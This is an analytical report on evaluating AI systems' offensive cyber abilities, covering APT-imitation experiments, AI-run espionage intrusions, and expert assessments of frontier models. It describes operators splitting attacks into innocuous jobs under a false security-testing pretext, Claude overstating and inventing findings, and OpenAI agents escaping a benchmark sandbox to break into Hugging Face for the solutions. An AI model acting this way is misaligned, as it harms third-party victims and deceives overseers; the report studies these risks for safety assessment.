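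Chen and colleagues also tested models on 65 tasks that spanned several machines, and success rates ranged from 10.8% to 29.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 did about equally well overall but succeeded on quite different network layouts, so measuring even a narrow skill like persistence may require several tests.

### Imitating state-linked groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) put AI attackers and AI defenders in the same network. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a well-resourced group that pursues its targets over a long period. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to behave like one of five groups from MITRE's catalogue: APT28, APT29 and APT44 (linked to Russia), APT41 (linked to China) and Lazarus (linked to North Korea).

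The researchers ran each imitation in two simulated networks and against two defenders, for a total of 20 experiments. One defender was also Opus 4.6. The other was a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, the company that employs many of the researchers. Each defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack, and could read alerts, block addresses, change passwords and lock accounts throughout. The defense was much more active than in Zero Energy, where nobody responded to the alarms.

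To see how well the agents imitated the groups, the researchers compared the techniques in each attack with MITRE's profile of the group:

precision = observed techniques that appear in the profile / all observed techniques.

In the network where the attackers got furthest, precision ranged from 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38) to 80% for APT29 (33 of 41). Balassone and colleagues conclude that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that ordinary individuals can now imitate state hackers.

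Precision is weak support for that conclusion because groups share many techniques. If 75% of the techniques in the APT29 imitation had also matched the Lazarus profile, the 80% would be little evidence of which group it resembled. Balassone and colleagues report no such comparison between profiles, and no analyst tried to identify the attackers. They also write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", since each attack covered at most about a third of the profile's techniques that were possible on the network. The agents used no custom malware, encrypted control channels or methods for destroying evidence, and an investigator who knew the real groups would probably notice their absence.

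There is better evidence that the attacks resembled one another. All 20 began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing, whichever group the agent was supposed to imitate. In 8 of the 10 attacks on the weaker network, the agents took over the defenders' device-management software and sent commands through it, although none of the profiles suggested this.

This could make it harder to work out which group is behind an attack. An investigator comparing groups A and B should in principle reason that

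new odds of A over B = old odds × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B).

A distinctive habit helps an investigator identify the attacker because it is much more probable if one group is responsible than if the other is. If both groups use the same AI agent, and the agent opens every intrusion in the same way, the ratio of those probabilities is close to 1 and the evidence does little to distinguish the groups. The investigator might still learn which agent was used, which could be useful if its developer keeps records of customers' activity.

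Balassone and colleagues call this the "collapse" of attribution by TTPs, which seems premature. They used one attacking model and one main set of agent software, so the similarities may be peculiar to that combination. Attribution also relies on evidence from servers, payments, victims and intelligence sources, none of which the experiment included. The experiment does suggest that a model can obscure who is using it without any skill at deception, because all its users end up attacking in the same way. A test that scores a model on deliberately erasing its traces would not measure this effect.

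### What stopped the attackers

The outcomes depended almost entirely on the network. In a simulated company of about 20 machines, the attackers won all ten experiments and took control of 2 to 12 machines. In a military scenario of about 15 machines, split between two organisations, the defenders won or drew all ten. The attackers' only success there was taking two machines after one defender's session had ended.

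An intruder could move easily between machines in the company's network, and some of its security tools still had their default passwords. The military network had barriers between its sections. Balassone and colleagues therefore credit segmentation for the military results and consider changing default passwords the most useful thing a defender did in the company network. Opus 4.6 changed more of these passwords than the smaller defender and lost an average of 4.6 machines per experiment, while the smaller defender lost 9.8.

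The two networks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The short length of the attacks may also have helped the military defenders. In the team's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over the military network and 4 to take over the company's. The new attacks lasted about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing because the attackers had stopped finding new approaches and were repeating their scans. That may be true of Opus 4.6, but a newer model might keep finding new approaches for longer.

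The company results are more worrying for an assessment of hazard, because an AI defender was present, had a head start and usually noticed the attack, yet never kept the attacker out. A test with defenders is more realistic than one without, but "defended" can describe anything from a network with a determined security team to one with a monitoring system that still has its default password.

### Whether speed can replace stealth

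If an attacker can finish before anybody reacts, hiding may be unnecessary, and an evaluation that ignores it might lose little. An intrusion succeeds if

time to reach the objective < time until detection + time until an effective response.

Stealth gives an attacker more time before detection, and speed reduces the time needed to reach the objective. An attacker can therefore compensate for less of one with more of the other, at least if the objective can be achieved quickly, like locking a hotel's booking system and demanding a ransom.

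The imitation study offers good evidence that detection does not save a network without an effective response. In the ten company experiments, the defenders noticed the attacker seven times, between eight minutes and two hours into the attack, and lost every time. The fastest detection was of the imitation of APT28, which is still credited with taking over 12 machines, including the defender's own. In another experiment, the imitation of Lazarus controlled the whole network within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed.

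Speed also helps attackers before an attack starts. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found that software developers had just fixed a security flaw in their public code. The model had a working exploit five hours after the fix, about four days before users received the corrected version. A criminal group with such an exploit could attack many organisations in the meantime, and would not need to stay hidden in any of them for long.

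But the same study shows that speed and volume can fail. In the military network, attackers made tens of thousands of conspicuous password guesses and made no progress. Most of the defenders noticed them within 90 minutes. One never did, but the barriers between sections of the network still held. A fast attacker without an open route needs time to find one, so stealth becomes valuable again.

Models may also be worse at racing a defender than their speed suggests. Irregular repeatedly found that performance fell when tasks demanded quick decisions. A model that can write an exploit in an afternoon might therefore still react badly when a defender closes a connection and it has a minute to respond. None of the four tests scores that reaction separately.

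The ransomware worm WannaCry displayed a ransom demand on the computers it locked, yet it still spread around the world within a day in May 2017. But its visibility also allowed a security researcher to examine it and trigger a built-in off switch within hours. Seven months later, the United States publicly blamed North Korea. A definition of severe hazard that required an attack to be hard to detect would have excluded WannaCry, despite the enormous damage it did.

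Loud attacks also shorten the useful life of an exploit. Defenders who have seen it used against a thousand companies can study it and repair the flaw, whereas a spy may use the same exploit quietly for years. Speed also doesn't hide where a ransom payment goes. Most importantly, some objectives, such as reading a ministry's correspondence for a year, require access for far longer than 84 minutes, however good the model is.

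OpenAI allows for both mass extortion and long-term espionage in its list of skills behind severe incidents, where it describes consistency as letting attackers scale damage "and/or avoid discovery". Exploit tests and tests on undefended networks measure much of what makes a model dangerous for mass extortion, but mainly the break-in for long-term espionage. A survival test like *CyberPersistBench* adds only the ability to return after a restart. A developer that wants one threshold to cover both would have to specify how much a poor evasion score should count in each case.

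## Target choice and campaign planning in intrusions run with AI

Before breaking in, a real intruder has to decide whom to attack, learn what the target has and how it works, and choose when to begin. In a hacking contest, the organisers make these decisions for the players. Since late 2025, investigators have described several intrusions in which AI did much of the hands-on work. In the espionage cases, people still seem to have supplied most of the strategy, sometimes by building it into software beforehand. The clearest example of AI choosing its own victim came from a test that went wrong.

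### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

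The group had written software that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the work with Claude as follows:

| Phase | Claude | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost no part | Entered each target |
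| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several organisations at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Authorised their use, above all on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted files and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
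| Handover | Kept detailed records of the attack | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. Choosing victims is not tactical work, so that figure could reach 100% while people still picked every target. A share of the labour is also a poor guide to who controlled the campaign. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore somewhere between

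5 / (360 + 5) ≈ 1%

and

20 / (120 + 20) ≈ 14%,

but those few minutes included the final decision about what to steal.

Supervision of this kind takes little time. In another of Anthropic's examples, an operator needed 2 to 10 minutes to review Claude's findings and approve an exploit. At that rate, one person could make the same decision for 30 targets in one to five hours. A state agency that already knows whom it wants to spy on loses very little by choosing the targets itself, so leaving target choice out of a test may not leave out anything such an agency needs from a model.

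The operators also had good reason to check Claude's work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a capture-the-flag contest, the server rejects an invented flag immediately, but in espionage somebody has to read a stolen document to judge whether it is important.

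Roughly speaking, people chose which organisations to target, and Claude made some judgments about the value of the machines and files within them. It identified which systems in a network looked important, and it sorted the stolen data without detailed instructions. Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators agreed with Claude's sorting, which would have been the closest thing to a score for this skill.

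### Doubts about the evidence

Critics objected mainly to calling the campaign autonomous. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* recalls that researchers thought the campaign had still required significant human work. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly described a skilled team getting useful tactical help from a model that lacked the "strategic coherence" to run a campaign alone. Irregular had found the same weakness in realistic test environments, where models usually wrote correct commands and suggested sensible next steps but lost track of the wider network and struggled when a route was blocked.

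Anthropic's report is consistent with this, since it lists the human decisions itself. But it also describes the campaign as "largely executed without human intervention", which a reader could easily take to include the planning.

More seriously, outsiders can't check much of the account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. It also saw only the work that passed through Claude. If the operators spent weeks choosing the 30 organisations, renting servers and reading stolen files, Anthropic would have had little or no record of it. Its estimate that people did 10–20% of the work is therefore probably too low for the campaign as a whole. The attack's speed, which reached several operations per second, is good evidence that nobody was typing each command, but it isn't evidence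 about who made the plan.

The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, and most of the code it wrote itself connected them to Claude. Anthropic concludes that cyber capabilities increasingly come from "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation". This is a problem for a developer whose tests concentrate on difficult exploits, because the campaign seems to have depended more on coordinating many routine steps. But Claude did write exploits for the flaws it found, and a model that failed every exploitation test would have been much less useful to the group.

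### Four days in Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an intrusion into government systems in Asia, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that it had happened in Taiwan. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the attackers' software ran up to eight AI agents at once, in 12 waves over about four days in early July. It mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employees' accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. The ministry began issuing advisories on 20 July, well after the last wave.

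Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that experts believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Liu also reports that the ministry described it as a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. These descriptions may refer to different parts of the operation. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that people appeared to have selected the initial targets and objectives, and that agents could then do much of the rest.

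People had also shaped how the agents made decisions. Dream wrote that a system which works at this level takes more than "just" running a model, and that its builders had to adjust how the agents were coordinated and fine-tune the "decision logic". Part of that logic was a method for choosing between possible attacks. The system first rated its confidence in each finding, then scored whole attack chains. SecureWorld says that it multiplied the fraction of steps already confirmed by the estimated probability of an insurmountable obstacle. It presumably used the probability that there was no such obstacle, since otherwise hopeless attacks would score best:

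score = (confirmed steps / all steps) × (1 − probability of an insurmountable obstacle).

If the system had confirmed three of an attack's four steps and estimated a 20% chance of an insurmountable obstacle, the score would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. For its most successful attack, the system predicted a 99% chance of success, and 84 of the 85 accounts (98.8%) then gave access to internal systems. This was closer to one correct prediction than to 85, because all the accounts depended on the same trust between systems and were likely to work once one of them did.

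The score, as SecureWorld describes it, also has no term for how much a target is worth. It could help the system choose between two ways into a network, but not identify which of two networks was more valuable. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that an AI agent can't know which of an organisation's 21 systems "actually matters to the business". That is probably too strong, since Claude had sorted stolen files by value the year before. But a system that ranked its options only by the chance of success would tend to pick easy targets over important ones.

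In other ways, the Taiwan system planned better than Irregular's description of late-2025 models would suggest. Between waves, it ran what its logs called "Learning Cycles", in which agents searched public security research for techniques that suited the government's systems, then used them in the next wave. It also discarded seven false findings, including a supposed flaw that turned out to be a slow email server. Claude's operators had to catch such errors themselves. A system can check technical findings like these by trying again, but it has no equally simple way to check whether a personnel file is useful to an intelligence service.

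The operation later widened to government IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency, a government email system and at least seven energy companies, all of which the agents scanned for weaknesses. This could be the best evidence in the case that AI chose targets, but the accounts don't make clear who decided to add them. CyberScoop quotes Dream as writing that "the attacker" expanded the operation, which could mean the people or the software. SecureWorld writes that "the system" moved on. If an operator added a list of energy companies between waves, the agents' role was much less strategic than it sounds.

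### Other intrusions in 2026

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Telegram to give orders to an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent found targets with a search engine for internet-connected machines, obtained exploit tools and began attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation. This was nearly the reverse of Anthropic's case, in which people picked the victims and the model broke in.

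The agent was looking for machines with particular weaknesses, so it was choosing targets by how exposed they were. A test could score that skill quite easily. Its designers could build a thousand simulated machines, put known flaws in 50 of them and count how many of those the model found. Choosing by value would be harder to score, because the designers would first have to say what each machine was worth and to whom.

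An intrusion into Thailand's finance ministry became public because the attackers left files exposed on a server in Hong Kong. The security company Hunt.io found them between 9 and 13 July 2026, while the operation was still going on. Hunt.io's report, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), describes an agent exploring the ministry's network by itself in a setting nicknamed "YOLO". The attackers got into several of the ministry's systems. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the exposed files included malware, stolen credentials and the agent's own logs.

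Dream also learned about the Taiwan operation from an exposed archive, which held nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files. Researchers therefore know most about operators who were careless with their files, and a group that planned well enough to protect its workspace might never appear in such reports. The public cases are good evidence that AI can do much of the work for people with poor operational security, but they can't show how a disciplined intelligence service divides the work or whether it trusts a model with more of the planning.

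Counts of incidents need similar care. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) lists seven incidents from November 2025 to August 2026. In one, an attacker called JADEPUFFER broke in through an AI workflow platform and then extorted money over a database. But the list includes both attacks that people ordered and AI systems that escaped from their test environments, and only the escapes could show a model attacking someone whom nobody wanted to attack.

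### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known escape is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI researchers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder tampered with its public models or datasets.

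The following week, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. They had been working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports that the agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and broke into Hugging Face to try to get the benchmark's solutions. On the way, they used a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026). Nobody had assigned either organisation as a target.

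The agents chose their target by working out that another organisation might hold something that would help them reach their goal, and then attacked it. Hugging Face was also a sensible place to look for a benchmark's solutions. ExploitGym's scoring did not count this reasoning, because it measures only whether a model exploits the assigned flaw. If the agents had returned with a stolen solution to the right flaw, the break-in might have raised their score, and the result would have looked like ordinary skill at writing exploits.

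Choosing a target was much easier for the agents than it is for a criminal, however. The benchmark had already determined that its own solutions were what was valuable, and few places were likely to have them. A ransomware group has to compare thousands of companies without knowing what any of them would pay. The agents' plan also went badly. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July it had deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. An experienced human intruder would probably have considered the consequences of being detected.

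OpenAI later turned the incident into a test by placing decoys around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Designers can score this kind of target choice automatically because they know which targets are forbidden. The test measures whether a model stays within its assignment, so a model that never targets a decoy might still be very good at choosing victims when asked. OpenAI considers Astra the more capable hacker of the two.

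### Why a good target has no flag

Target choice cannot be scored against a stored answer, because the right target depends on what the attacker wants. A hotel chain with weak security and plenty of cash may be ideal for an extortionist but useless to a spy, unless its guests include someone of interest to the spy, such as a foreign minister. Even after a successful attack, nobody learns what the other possible victims would have yielded, so the choice cannot be compared with the alternatives.

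Suppose a criminal group can attack the Hotel Meridian with a 90% chance of success and expects a ransom of $20,000. A larger chain would pay $500,000, but the chance of success is only 20%. If each attack costs $1,000, the expected profits are

0.9 × $20,000 − $1,000 = $17,000

for the Meridian, and

0.2 × $500,000 − $1,000 = $99,000

for the larger chain. A benchmark that counts successful break-ins would favour the Meridian, and so would the Taiwan system's scoring method. The group should prefer the larger chain, but only if its guess about the ransom is roughly right, and making that guess is most of the skill.

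Testers can score part of the work of gathering intelligence on a target, such as whether a model found every server in a network, and Google DeepMind's challenges already include reconnaissance. Testing whether the model can recognise which information matters is much harder. In a simulated company, the designers wrote every document, so anything unusual is likely to be a clue or a deliberate distraction. A real company, such as a hotel, has years of menus, staff rotas and complaints, with perhaps one email that reveals who can approve a large payment. Testers could get that realism by having models research real companies and employees, but they would then be preparing attacks on people who never agreed to take part.

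Timing is even harder to test. An extortionist may wait for a holiday weekend, when few security staff are working, or for the week before a merger, when a scandal would do the victim the most harm. Waiting is also risky, because somebody may repair the flaw in the meantime. Most simulated networks don't include such events, and a test usually starts whenever the tester runs it. A designer could add a calendar, but would have to guess how much each date was worth to the attacker, and the model's score would depend heavily on those guesses.

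Experts could supply the missing answers. A tester might describe 20 fictional companies, ask a model to rank them as targets for a particular kind of attacker, and compare its ranking with those of former intelligence officers or ransomware investigators. This would be inexpensive and might be useful, but it would measure agreement with specialists, who may disagree with one another. Past attacks would be a worse answer key because a model may remember them from training and the attackers may have chosen poor targets.

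There is also a fairly good argument that target choice is becoming less important. If attacks are cheap, a criminal can attack both of the hotel chains instead of choosing one. That would cost $2,000 and bring an expected profit of $116,000, more than attacking either one alone. The Taiwan system took much the same approach, scanning suppliers, an agency and energy companies in parallel. A developer worried mainly about mass extortion could reasonably spend its testing budget on measuring how cheaply a model can break in.

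The argument is weaker when an attacker has few attempts. A group with one valuable zero-day may lose it as soon as the first victim's investigators find it, so the choice of first victim matters a great deal. A government that attacks another country's power grid risks retaliation and can't treat the operation as one of a thousand attempts. Mass attacks also move some of the judgment to a later stage, because somebody has to decide which stolen files are worth reading, and in 2025 Claude did the first round of that sorting.

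### CyScenarioBench

The closest existing test of these skills supplies the target and examines the decisions that follow. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of scenarios based on real incidents. For each one, Irregular identifies the decisions the attackers faced and arranges them in an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes that records what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated organisation in which a model has to find a route, so remembering the original incident helps little.

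The scenarios are unusually varied. Some contain security tools that react to the attacker, and some have simulated employees, more or less cautious depending on their jobs, whom the model can try to deceive. In others, the model has to extract a password from a recording of a meeting. Irregular says that it assesses four abilities that other benchmarks often overlook:

- coordinating several techniques and sources of information, which it calls orchestration
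- choosing correctly when the route branches
- keeping to the constraints of the scenario
- recovering when the state of the network is not what the model expected

At the Hotel Meridian, for example, a model might have the passwords of a receptionist and an accountant. It would have to work out which machines each password works on, whether to explore the current machine further or move on, and which choice was less likely to alert the security team, a kind of decision that ordinary contest puzzles don't require.

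| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No scenario solved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

GPT-5.2-Codex dates from December 2025, so the whole rise took less than a year. Irregular reports that Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. The tenth contributed nothing to its average, so on the other nine it succeeded about

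59% × 10 / 9 ≈ 66%

of the time, if each scenario counts equally. Astra could therefore find a way through almost every scenario, but failed in about a third of its attempts even at those it could solve. For an attacker who gets only one attempt, that is a considerable risk.

With only ten scenarios, small differences between models mean little, but a rise of 32 points is harder to dismiss. The score of zero is less informative than either later score because it doesn't show how far the model got. Irregular's method includes recording how models fail, for example by choosing the wrong branch or planning their way into a dead end, but its published comparison of Sol and Astra gives only success rates. Success rates can't show whether Astra became better at planning or at carrying out the individual steps of a plan.

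GPT-5.2-Codex's zero on CyScenarioBench also came three months after Anthropic had caught a state-sponsored group using AI for most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. The models were different, but Irregular thought at the time that leading models in general were weak at strategy. The espionage group didn't need a model that could plan a campaign, because it had people to do the planning. The zero was reasonable evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex couldn't run a complex attack by itself, but very weak evidence about what it could do for a team that supplied the plan.

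Irregular suggests that success in its scenarios also means a model could guide a minimally skilled person through a complete attack. That is plausible, and the benchmark's design includes measures of how much knowledge the person would still need. But the scores for Sol and Astra come from models working alone. A novice might misunderstand the model's advice or give up halfway, and would still have to choose a target.

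Irregular uses "campaign" to mean a full attack simulation with several possible routes. GTG-1002's campaign covered about 30 organisations at once, and Hutchins and colleagues, who developed the Cyber Kill Chain, used the word for efforts that lasted years. The designers of CyScenarioBench have already chosen the organisation, the objective and when the attack begins. They also know that the objective is worth reaching and that at least one route leads to it, so a model never has to consider whether to abandon this victim and try another. The model still makes some smaller strategic decisions, such as which employee to deceive and when to contact them.

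Other realistic tests make the same decisions for the model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) uses the network's own logs to score models on seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of a company's network. In the consulting firm's original tests, 17 of 18 models got into the network, but every model was given the same network to attack.

Irregular could also let the model choose its target without much difficulty. It could put several simulated companies in one scenario, tell the model only what information to obtain, and let it work out which company was likely to have it. The designers would know the answer, so a computer could still check the result. This would reproduce the choice that OpenAI's agents made when they went to Hugging Face, but not the harder choice of what is worth stealing.

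## How experts judged GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, the best models scored close to perfect on many of the tests that a computer could mark, and OpenAI and Anthropic relied more on specialists for their biggest cyber decisions that year. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, and in September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level in its framework. Specialists can in principle judge tasks that have no stored answer, such as choosing a victim or planning a campaign, but in these two cases they mostly examined the skills that the contests test, finding and exploiting software flaws, though in real products.

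### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It cited expert assessments and internal test results from the previous few days. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

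In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold, which was precautionary wording like that of its first High rating in February. On 1 September, 25 days later, it said it believed that Astra met the threshold, a claim that needs stronger evidence. The rating also had greater practical consequences than the one in February. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections (though it attributes some of the pauses to the Hugging Face incident), and at first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work.

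OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes the evidence. OpenAI had retired its own capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests behind the High rating, because both were saturated. The card's evaluations also omit the third test, OpenAI's cyber range. OpenAI instead used four public and two internal benchmarks, all of which involve finding flaws, exploiting them or reverse-engineering compiled programs.

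One of the internal tests, Sandbox Bench, still has the format of a capture-the-flag contest. Astra had to recover protected flags in 22 challenges, but all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded in 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one.

OpenAI did not fully trust Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. A model can't have memorised an unpublished flaw, so it is worth testing models on current software, with experts checking whether their findings are new.

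### Forty-one hours on a browser

OpenAI's experts supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or influence the direction of the research. OpenAI explains that people who work with such agents normally steer them a good deal, by pointing them at a part of the program the people know well and stopping them from following dead ends.

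Astra received a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and the usual research tools. It had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, it had a chain of exploits that worked when the browser opened a web page. The chain escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to confine a hostile page, and ran commands on the computer.

The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to the machine before using that exploit.

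The request to adapt the browser attack was a minor human intervention, since any serious attacker would have tested the exploit on the official version. The test measured what Astra can do alone. The ban on expert advice probably made it harder than real misuse by a skilled group would be, because an experienced researcher working with the model might have reached the same result sooner.

One working exploit proves that Astra can produce one, but it is little evidence of how often Astra would succeed. OpenAI does not report the number of attempts, the cost, or whether Astra failed on any other product. If all 64 subagents worked on the browser for the full 41 hours, they did about 2,600 hours of work in total. A state could easily afford that, but a petty criminal might not be able to.

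### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber is a broader sample of 226 challenges on current, commercially available software and hardware, each with an objective that testers can verify. The challenges have no planted flaws or prepared routes to the objective, although the solution to some may be a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%), and Sol solved 34 (15%).

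| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None of 7 | None of 7 |

The difficulty levels are predictions, and they matched the results poorly. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Experts evidently struggle to predict how hard a real product will be to break, whereas the designer of a contest puzzle at least knows the intended solution. The Elite label has more support, but it covers only seven challenges, and a model with a 20% chance of solving each one would solve none of them about 21% of the time.

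Irregular describes three flaws that Astra found. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, in a common browser, let Astra run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so a complete attack would have needed another exploit. The third, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

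Irregular also reports that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that the model broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, though both may be true. OpenAI gave Astra a large team of subagents and more than a day to attack the browser, and Irregular may have allowed much less. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than "hardened", but neither company defines its term. It is therefore unclear whether the experts disagree about what Astra can do or only about what to call the targets.

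### Which condition Astra met

OpenAI never says whether Astra met the zero-day condition for Critical or the alternative, novel attacks from start to finish. Its card explains the rating by saying that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which is a paraphrase of the zero-day condition. The published evidence points the same way:

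| Part of the definition | Evidence in September |
|---|---|
| Functional zero-day exploits | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system, and several more from Irregular's tests |
| "Of all severity levels" | Several severe flaws and some lesser ones, but no breakdown by severity |
| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | Two hardened targets in OpenAI's tests; no fully hardened target in Irregular's |
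| Without human intervention | Experts supervised but gave no technical help |
| Or: novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | No test on a hardened network; success in 9 of 10 of Irregular's simulated scenarios |

The evidence is strong on autonomy and on whether the exploits worked. It is weakest on "many", because OpenAI describes only two hardened targets. OpenAI presumably infers that because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, a model that can break both can probably break many easier targets. That inference seems reasonable to me as a matter of safety policy, but it is not direct evidence.

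The second condition, about whole attacks, got much less attention. CyScenarioBench comes closest to testing it, but only with simulated organisations. OpenAI did not need more evidence because either condition is enough, and an exploit-writing test in effect settled the rating in September. Better evidence about whole attacks arrived three months later, when Astra succeeded in AISI's Zero Energy range.

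### Campaigns in the threat model

In the same system card's discussion of safeguards, OpenAI takes a wider view of danger. As in February, it assesses risk at the level of operations and campaigns, and it lists three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it considers whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort needed to find flaws, write reliable exploits, chain the steps together and "sustain an intrusion".

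The expert-led tests match the first scenario well, because a self-spreading attack needs a powerful exploit for common software and may not need to hide once released. The tests match the financial scenario less well, because a thief inside a bank's network may have to stay there for weeks while learning how payments work. None of the tests in the card's section on cyber capabilities measures whether Astra can keep its access for that long. The closest result is Astra's evasion score of 52% in Irregular's testing, almost the same as Sol's. The section also doesn't report a test on industrial equipment.

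OpenAI may know more than it has published, since the card summarises an internal report that contains details that could help attackers. The mismatch also has a sensible reason, which is that companies use thresholds to decide when to act, and waiting for proof that a model can sustain a campaign could mean acting too late. Safeguards then have to stop whatever people try. But the rating is evidence only that Astra can supply an exceptionally valuable part of a campaign, not that it can run one.

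### A restriction without a threshold

In April, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview without relying on a threshold. The model's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to its hacking skills, and adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card's assessment under that policy does not cover cyber attacks. Anthropic offered the withheld model to a group of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

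By then, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's contest-style tests. The company had shifted its attention to real software, where the model found zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with little human steering. Anthropic also built a test from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorting them into 50 categories. In each of 250 trials, a model started from one category and had to find a flaw that would let it run its own code. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections.

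Part of the task was deciding which crash to pursue. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview ended with the same two flaws, wherever it had started. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, and Anthropic suspects this was because it had recognised the two best flaws but lacked the skill to exploit them, so removing them made it look elsewhere. A benchmark that assigns one flaw per task could not have separated the ability to choose a flaw from the ability to exploit it.

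Anthropic also let outside partners test the cyber skills of an early version of Mythos Preview however they chose. Their results supported much the same limited conclusion as AISI's report, that the model could attack small company networks with weak security. The model also found no new way to escape a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on the zero-days.

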